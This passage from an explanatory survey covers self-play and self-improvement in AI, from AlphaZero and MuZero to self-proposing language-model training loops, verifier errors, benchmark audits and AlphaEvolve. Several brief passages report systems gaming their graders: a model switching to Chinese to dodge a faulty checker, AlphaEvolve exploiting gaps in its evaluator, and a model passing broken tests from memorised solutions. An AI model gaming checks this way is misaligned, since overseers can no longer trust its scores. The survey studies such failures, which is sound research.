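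The search made an even larger difference. The 40-day version had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 with the network alone, which was slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. This comparison probably understates what the search contributed, because even the network alone had learned from searches throughout its training.

### One method for three games

AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position. This doesn't work for chess, where pawns move only forwards, or for shogi, the Japanese form of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the symmetries for AlphaZero. They used the same search settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.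 They also dropped the 400-game selection matches and used the latest network instead.

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the leading chess program Stockfish and eight of 100 against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as its opponent, so the extra experience may have made up for not using the board's symmetries.

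The team trained a new network from scratch for each game, and people wrote the code that converted each board into the network's input. The chess input had separate entries for castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. Encoding the game this way required knowledge of the rules but apparently little ingenuity. When the researchers tried a simpler representation of chess and shogi moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

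### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces all three uses of the rules with a model it learns from its own games. The model converts the board into a set of numbers and predicts how they change after an imagined move. It doesn't have to reproduce the board, as long as the numbers lead to accurate predictions of good moves, rewards and the final result.

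MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set new records for the average and median score across 57 Atari video games.

MuZero's real games took place in software that applied the rules. The software gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move and reported who had won. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the board-game results as achieved "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of the moves MuZero imagined but not of the real games. The designers also used their knowledge of chess when they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last 8, so that it could predict draws correctly.

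### How much was built in?

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero as a significant step towards AI research's long-standing ambition of superhuman performance "with no human input". In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that such programs were far from the blank slate this wording implied. He attributed a system's abilities to its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and to its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three categories. DeepMind's programmers had written the tree search, supplied the rules and the structure of the board, and chosen convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus pointed out that even the decision to leave out board symmetries for chess was presumably based on human knowledge.

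Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which was given no rules, used no game-specific representations beyond the screen, score and joystick, and had no tree search. He assumed that this system could not have mastered Go without changes, and inferred that some of AlphaGo's strength came from its added structure. He also noted that most of the 17 people behind AlphaGo Zero knew Go well, and that one was Fan Hui. This last point is weaker than it seems, because the AlphaGo Zero paper credits Fan Hui with work on the evaluation framework, not the learning algorithm or the search.

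The counterargument is that the remaining human contribution was small, general and reusable. Silver and colleagues list only five kinds of domain knowledge in AlphaZero: a grid-shaped input and output, the rules, the coding of special rules and moves, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length. AlphaZero used none of Stockfish's hand-made measures of pawn structure and king safety, specialised rules for ignoring bad moves, library of openings or table of solved endgames. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

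MuZero later provided evidence for both sides. Marcus had observed that the earlier programs depended entirely on programmers to embed the rules, and MuZero showed that tree search could work without them. But MuZero still used tree search, and a version that Schrittwieser and colleagues trained without it on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. Marcus had also predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of the earlier ones. He was partly right, because MuZero needed less knowledge of each game but an extra mechanism for learning how the game works.

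The two sides largely agree about what the programs contained but disagree about what to compare it with. AlphaZero had very little built in compared with Stockfish, but a great deal compared with a blank slate. Search alone added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, so a short list of human inputs can account for much of a program's performance. The series does prove that a program can reach superhuman strength in these games without expert examples or expert advice about strategy.

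### An exact judge

Marcus thought AlphaGo Zero's success might extend to other games with two players, opposed interests, no chance and no hidden information, but saw no reason to expect it elsewhere. He complained that the conclusion of the AlphaGo Zero paper didn't mention this limit. Silver and colleagues had written that their approach was "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", but in the methods section, where fewer readers would see it. MuZero later extended the approach to single-player video games, but not to games with hidden information, such as poker.

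The loop also depended on an unusually good verifier. Software needs so little computation to score a game of Go that AlphaZero could learn from 21 million games. The score is exact because winning under the rules is the goal itself. Every game also gets a result.

People still had to make the games' rules complete. The scoring rules that human Go players use don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, and its designers ended any game that reached 722 moves. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's designers declared very long games drawn.

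Most tasks that people give to language models have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine the result of any game the program plays. No program can determine exactly whether a summary is fair or whether advice will turn out well. An answer checker for mathematics comes closer, but it works only on problems for which someone has supplied an answer. Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of new positions, against an opponent that improved as it did. A language model learning mathematics needs another source of problems, or has to generate them itself.

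## Where do the training problems come from?

People used to write nearly all the problems used to train language models in mathematics and programming. Since 2022, researchers have had models write more of them, and some now describe their systems as learning from "zero data". In these systems the model writes the individual problems, but people still choose what kinds it may propose and how to reward its proposals. The base model's training data also already includes many problems written by people.

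### From hand-written tasks to formal statements

Self-Instruct, a method that Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, was an early way to generate many training tasks from a small set written by people. Software put a few of these seed tasks into a prompt, and the language model GPT-3 continued the list with new tasks and then answered them. A filter dropped tasks that were too similar to earlier ones, and the rest joined the pool used for later prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the generated tasks and answers. The process did not verify that the answers were right, which matters less for teaching a model to follow instructions than for teaching it mathematics.

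RLVR needs answers that software can check, so researchers turned to exams, competitions, textbooks and programming sites, where people had already written problems and worked out the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with ten models that other groups had trained on curated sets. These sets ranged from 2,000 programming problems to 484,000 problems in mathematics and programming.

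AlphaProof, a theorem prover that DeepMind announced in 2024, also began with problems that people had written. It works in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, so its problems need no reference answers. Competition problems are written in ordinary language, so DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of them into Lean. AlphaProof then practised by trying to prove or disprove each statement. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because it was still a precise statement. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where solving a mistranslated problem would have earned no points, people translated the problems by hand.

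### Choosing problems a model can learn from

A raw collection of problems usually needs filtering. Software can find most duplicates by comparing the wording of problems, and the same comparison can remove problems that also appear in the tests. Telling whether a problem is answerable is harder. A problem may refer to a missing diagram, or have several correct answers when the collection records only one.

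Some errors remain after this filtering. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR, a curated set, and tested 14 of them individually. One had a wrong recorded answer, and another was so difficult that the model almost never solved it. The recorded answer to a third was 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate.

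Difficulty matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if its attempts all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts and a reward of 1 or 0, the formula from the first section gives these advantages:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each incorrect attempt | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
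| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Generating eight answers takes computing time even when every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem half the time, about 99% of its groups of eight answers will contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 95%, only about 34% will.

Researchers therefore often run the model on each problem several times before training and discard those it always or never solves. This filter can't distinguish a very hard problem from one whose recorded answer is wrong, because the model appears to fail at both. Its results also go out of date as the model improves, since a problem that was difficult at the start of training may soon be too easy. A fixed collection gradually runs out of useful problems, which is one reason to let a model propose new ones that suit its current ability.

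### Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, one language model proposes problems and also solves them. Every problem involves a short Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 10. Zhao and colleagues defined three types of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output, 10.
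- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that works. Both 3 and −3 are correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

For a deduction or abduction task, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one, then writes a program and an input. Software runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails, gives two different outputs or uses one of several forbidden packages. If the program passes, its output completes the task. For an induction task, the model takes an earlier program and proposes new inputs and a description, and the software calculates the outputs.

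The model then attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The proposer gets nothing if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and otherwise gets 1 minus the success rate. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 for a task that the model solves once and 0.125 for one it solves seven times, so it does best with tasks that are very hard but not impossible. Badly formatted responses are penalized in both roles. Training updates the same model on both sets of rewards, and the cycle repeats.

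Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the base model could have started without it. They contributed more by choosing the three task types, writing separate prompts for proposing and solving each type, and setting the rewards and the rules for a valid program. They also chose Python, which made it possible to get a correct answer to every accepted task without asking a person.

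Their ablations on Qwen2.5-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, give some idea of how much these choices mattered. The full method raised the model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8. Training on deduction tasks alone raised it to 43.3, so half of the seven-point gain depended on the other two task types. Training only the solver and leaving the proposer unchanged raised it to 45.4. In this experiment, the variety of task types that people had designed mattered more than teaching the model to propose better tasks.

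Absolute Zero is best known for beating models trained on tens of thousands of human problems, but its lead depended partly on the choice of base model. Starting from a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for programming, it scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best competitor, which started from the general version and trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored 46.8. The result is still impressive, because a model trained only on its own programming tasks came close to one trained on human mathematics problems.

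### R-Zero and the reliability of its answers

Absolute Zero can use only problems whose answers a Python program can check. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed *R-Zero* to work on ordinary mathematics questions without such a checker. It starts with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them.

Each round begins by training the Challenger. For every question it writes, the Solver produces ten answers, and the most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is:

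reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½| − a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch

Without the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0 if all ten agree. The reward can't fall below zero. Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a theoretical result in which the Solver's minimum room for improvement is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

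The Challenger then stops learning and writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and software keeps the questions on which three to seven of the answers agree. The Solver trains on these with GRPO and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. In the next round, the Challenger targets the improved Solver.

People never write a question or an answer in this cycle, but they describe the questions they want. In the Challenger's prompt, they tell it to act as an expert who writes competition problems. They list fields of mathematics, warn against textbook clichés and famous contest problems, and ask for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The restriction to mathematics may not be essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better on most tests, and a 4-billion-parameter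 model did about as well as before.

The filter was more important. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, and its average on tests of general reasoning had risen from 26.3 to 31.2. Without the filter, the general reasoning average reached only 26.7, so that gain almost disappeared. The researchers took the range of three to seven from earlier work.

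The labels became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The labels matched those answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, gave 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. Both models can make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but accuracy fell in both checks.

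R-Zero's design makes some decline likely. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's answers are divided, and the filter removes any question on which most of those answers agree. A majority vote is therefore weak evidence of the right answer on the questions that remain. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python computes the output, however hard the task is for the model.

The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose to 49.1 by the third round and fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce variety or amplify a model's existing biases. When they used one model for both roles, as in Absolute Zero, the labels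 were worse from the start and performance peaked after the first round.

Human problems were still useful. Huang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model directly on a human-labeled set. This version did better than R-Zero, which used self-made problems, on six of ten tests and worse on four, mostly by small margins. The best result came from running R-Zero first and then training on the human-labeled set. This scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labeled set alone.

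### Self-proposing systems in 2026

Later systems have applied the same idea to tasks other than short questions. Chen and colleagues describe Agent0, in which one agent sets tasks and another carries them out with tools. They think the approach works best when a program can check the results, as in theorem proving. They also report that collapse is the default unless developers control which problems enter the training set and tie the reward to something reliable. Another common failure is that the proposer settles on a narrow range of problems that earn high rewards, so the solver stops encountering anything new.

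Models that handle images need pictures as well as questions to train on. *MM-Zero* (2026) introduces a system with three roles that generates both. A Proposer invents a visual concept and a question, a Coder writes a program that draws the image, and a Solver answers the question. The system doesn't need the starting collection of images that such systems usually require, but this limits the training images to those a program can draw. Marvo, the system in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), builds on R-Zero but uses an existing pool of images.

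Marvo's developers also criticise R-Zero's reward because it measures only how confused the solver is. A question may confuse the solver without teaching it when to use a tool, which is the skill they want. More generally, any reward for the proposer reflects somebody's idea of which problems are worth practising. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge to R-Zero's Challenger and Solver. *LongZero* (2026), which concerns reasoning over long texts, lists other extensions to games and agents, as well as one system whose self-play starts from a single topic that a person supplies. Because these systems work on different tasks, their scores don't show which is strongest.

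### What "zero data" leaves out

The word "zero" means something different in each system's name. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no worked solutions but did use human questions and answers. Absolute Zero and R-Zero used no existing set of questions and answers for the reinforcement-learning stage, apart from one trivial program in Absolute Zero. All three language models still relied on human data, because each started from a base model trained on it.

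Yang and colleagues say that in the fully synthetic method, the model draws on its "Inner Self" and no longer depends on external data. The model does generate each new problem itself, but R-Zero's prompt can ask for a competition problem in one sentence only because the base model has already learned from human text what competition problems are like. For the same reason, the prompt has to tell the model to avoid famous problems, and this instruction doesn't guarantee that its questions are original.

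The base model's training text is the largest human input by volume. Yang and colleagues list its usual sources as web pages, encyclopedias, discussion sites, computer code, scientific papers and books. The largest collections contain more than 100 trillion tokens. People traditionally wrote the rules for selecting this text, which took considerable expertise, but models now do some of the selecting. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, a language model rated pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings filtered the rest. Models trained on the selected pages scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

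The base model's contribution is harder to measure, but the same method can have very different effects on different models. Absolute Zero raised the average score of the programming version of Qwen2.5-7B by 10.2 points and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2. Training on a curated human set raised the Llama model's score by only 4.5 points, so the small gain wasn't specific to self-made problems. Larger versions of the Qwen programming model also gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. These models differ in design and computing power as well as in the text they were trained on, so the comparisons can't isolate the value of the human text.

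### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised for mathematics, on a single human-supplied geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics questions, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on the full set of 1,209 problems. Its average across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with the full set.

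The human input went beyond the one problem used for training. To find good candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its success rate on each varied during training. This ranking turned out not to be essential, because 12 of the 14 problems they tested individually raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. Each training step used 128 copies of the chosen problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times, so it learned from 1,024 of its own attempts per step and more than a million over a full run.

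The last step of another successful problem, about the force of wind on a sail, is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before any training, the model gave this answer in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The answer on record was 12.8, so the verifier rejected these more accurate answers. Training on the problem still raised the MATH500 score to about 74%. The training probably made the model use its existing abilities more reliably, since it can hardly have learned much mathematics from one inaccurate answer to a problem it could already nearly solve.

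Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the training formula. One part of the formula, the entropy term, encourages more varied output whether or not the answers are correct. With this term alone, and no reward for correct answers, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. They also tried false labels for the sail problem. With the label 929725, an answer the model never produced, the score reached 64.4%, close to the result without any reward. With the label 4, an error the untrained model sometimes made, the score reached only 57.0%, because the model could produce that answer and be rewarded for it.

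The untrained model's score of 36.0% may have been misleadingly low. In one example, it repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. Training on almost any problem could correct this kind of fault. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better formatting may explain most of the gain from some of their problems, and that it explains a large part of the gain from the full set. The sail problem had some effect beyond formatting, since removing the reward for correct answers from the full formula reduced its result from 74.8% to 65.4%.

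The effect was also much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its average across the six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%. One problem can therefore replace many when the base model already has the ability, but the experiment doesn't show that one problem can teach a model an ability it lacks.

### Had the models already seen the tests?

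Part of Qwen's apparent ability may be memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models only the beginning of questions from MATH500. The models could often complete the question word for word and then give the correct answer. Llama models rarely could, and Qwen2.5 also failed on questions from a test published after its release. The MATH500 questions had probably been in Qwen2.5's training data. This is called contamination, and it needn't have been deliberate, because the questions had been on the public web for years.

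Contamination makes a rise in MATH500 scores hard to interpret. A model that had already been trained on the questions may score better after further training because it reasons better, or because it has become better at retrieving and presenting answers it had memorized. In the second case, people contributed directly by writing both the questions and the solutions.

Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A model that can complete a question has seen it in earlier training, but the model had already memorized the same questions before this training and still scored only 36.0%. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and training with correct rewards improved Qwen's results on those too. Training with random rewards did not, a result the next section discusses along with verifiers.

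The 2025 AIME provides another check, because it took place several months after the release of Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues found that training on 1,209 problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on this competition from 6.7% to 14.6%, and training on the sail problem raised it to 10.8%. The scores are averages over eight attempts at each question, but the competition has only 30 questions, so the second gain is little more than one extra question. These results suggest that some of the improvement is real, but the gains are too small to show how much of the far larger rise on MATH500 came from memory.

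## Who decides whether an answer is right?

An improvement loop can learn from a problem only if something grades the attempts. Absolute Zero used Python to calculate the right answer to every task. Most loops need people to write the verifier, or at least to give it reference answers. Verifiers make mistakes, and the model is trained on wrong grades just as it is on correct ones.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that AI systems learn from in improvement loops, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. They observe that systems with higher-ranked signals have shown stronger self-improvement. But even with a proof checker, somebody has to state the problem correctly.

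### Five kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What people usually supply | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Reference answers, rules for comparing them | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | The tests and the task description | Accepts a faulty program, or rejects a valid one that differs from the author's |
| Proof checker | The problem in formal language | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
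| Numerical evaluator | A scoring formula and constraints | Gives a high score to something that breaks the real constraint |
| Model judge | A prompt and often a rubric | Accepts a plausible wrong answer |

An answer matcher finds the final answer in a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such matchers accept are right. However, the matchers miss 7% to 14% of right answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. When one audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the settings.

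Unit tests check a program only on chosen inputs, so they can miss faults that those inputs don't trigger. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, but it does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If the formal version of a problem accidentally includes the assumption that a number is both odd and even, any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless. An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs reported 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

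A model judge is a language model that grades responses, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In one study, the votes of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

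A judge that grades more accurately cannot correct a bad rubric. In one experiment on medical questions, researchers trained a model using a strong judge that applied a rubric. Other judges, without the rubric, preferred the answers the model gave before this training on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had omitted or mis-scored something that affected their preferences.

### A right answer in the wrong form

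Suppose the answer to a probability problem is 1/2, and the model makes eight attempts. Three correctly answer "1/2", one correctly answers "0.5", and four are wrong. GRPO's formula gives different advantages depending on the verifier's mistakes:

| Attempts | No mistakes | Rejects "0.5" | Accepts one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that answer "1/2" | +1.00 | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| One that answers "0.5" | +1.00 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
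| One wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Three other wrong answers | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1.29 |

A checker that compares text rejects "0.5", so training makes that whole attempt less probable, including its sound reasoning. The three accepted attempts still reinforce the right method, so the model mainly learns to write fractions. This can raise the model's score under the same checker without improving its mathematics.

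If all the correct attempts had used decimals, every reward would have been zero, and a filter that runs before training might have discarded the problem as too hard.

Accepting a wrong answer directly reinforces the error. The effect is largest on problems the model cannot solve, where one accepted wrong answer among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65.

For errors that occur at random, a simple quantity predicts how fast the model learns:

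J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. It is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500 and 0.50 for the model judge. In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative.

Some models can tolerate many random errors. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. The type of error also matters. In a programming experiment, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

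Real verifiers make systematic mistakes, so a model can learn to avoid false rejections. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model began answering in Chinese. False acceptances that a model learns to trigger are more dangerous, and a later section covers them.

### Experts' tests and OpenAI's audits

SWE-bench, a 2023 set of programming tasks, shows how hard it is for people to write good tests. Each task comes from an issue that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue and the old code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own solutions, so the tests sometimes require details that are missing from the issue.

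OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

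At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't cover. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

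OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and OpenAI did not look for faults in the problems it left out of the audit. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since faulty tests can make its models look weaker than they are, but it published examples that others can check.

Some models could pass these tests because they had memorized the human solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not ask for, and in its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added the parameter in a particular release. A faulty test can therefore reward a model for having seen the original programmer's work.

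OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

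The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if the tests cover too little, because incomplete solutions then pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks.

Both benchmarks are used for evaluation rather than training, so the audits don't show that these faults changed what any model learned. Similar tests do grade training tasks, but their effect varies. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment with MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate tests changed by only 0.20. The weak tests exaggerated the model's progress without making the model worse.

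### The evaluators behind AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to improve computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer first supplies instructions with expert guidance, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
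2. A language model writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs each version and gives it a score.
4. The best versions join the collection from which the system selects next time.

The language model's weights stay the same. What improves is the collection of programs, and the evaluator determines what counts as an improvement.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, mostly asked it for programs that search for a good construction. The evaluator might run each program for 100 seconds and score the best construction the program found. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several.

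The team's choice of scoring formula made the search faster and more successful on one problem, which was to arrange as many cylinders as possible so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching cylinders would have given the same score to an arrangement that nearly worked and one that was far off. The team instead based the score on the distances between cylinders, so a program could earn credit for moving them closer together.

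People also had to make the evaluator strict enough. If a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a program can produce a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve exploiting gaps of this kind.

Advice in the prompt also made a difference. The team found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the particular problem. An experiment on Nikodym sets shows how little advice could be enough. The aim was to find as small a set as possible in a finite plane of q² points, where every point in the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

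Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible, without explaining how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q<sup>3/2</sup> points, and eventually reached the known result. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1.03 million. AlphaEvolve built the sets itself, but it needed a hint based on what earlier mathematicians had achieved.

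People continued the work after some runs. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction, and the team simplified it by hand into a better one. For a related problem in three dimensions, other AI systems proved that a construction worked and checked the proof in Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for this, so the team checked them by hand.

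Estimates of the human effort differ. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and that they got better at it with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts working for many months to find constraints and scoring that would lead to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if a well-understood problem is quick to set up but working out what to ask for is slow. Georgiev and colleagues say in their abstract that systems like AlphaEvolve can discover constructions autonomously, but in their conclusion they attribute the best results to the combination of human expertise and AlphaEvolve's computing.

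### Improvement under random rewards

One way to measure what a verifier contributes is to replace its marks with random ones. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points. With correct rewards, it rose by 29.1 points. About 74% of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were right.

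This percentage applies to only one model and one test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model was released.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because each attempt is equally likely to get a positive or negative advantage. One explanation for Qwen's improvement is the clipping term in GRPO, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 90% can fall only to 72% before the term stops the decrease, but the upper limit of 108% never stops an increase, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Random updates can therefore make tokens that were already likely even more likely. This would help Qwen if its usual methods, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, already suited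 the test.

A second explanation is the contamination described in the previous section. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each one, so random rewards may have helped it retrieve answers it had memorised. This would also explain why only correct rewards produced stable gains on Mingqi Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems.

The cause of the gains from random rewards remains disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change how varied a model's output is, and that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. It attributes them to the model's strength, and reports that some models outside the Qwen family improved too. The paper treats its training problems as uncontaminated because they do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data.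 The model could still have memorised test questions, and the paper notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination.

The wording of the prompt can affect training even when the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before each string. The results differed sharply, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models. According to the paper, a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

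These experiments make it difficult to attribute a fixed share of the improvement to a verifier. Correct marks raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than random marks did, but almost all the lasting improvement on the new arithmetic problems depended on correct marks. If a paper reports a gain from RLVR without a random-reward comparison, readers can't tell how much of the gain depended on correct marks.

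### Training a verifier

Researchers have also tried to automate the verifier. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often misses errors in its own solution but can find them when given a correct one. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a problem, an attempt and the reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, and learns to give the same response as the teacher. The student also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the reference answer.

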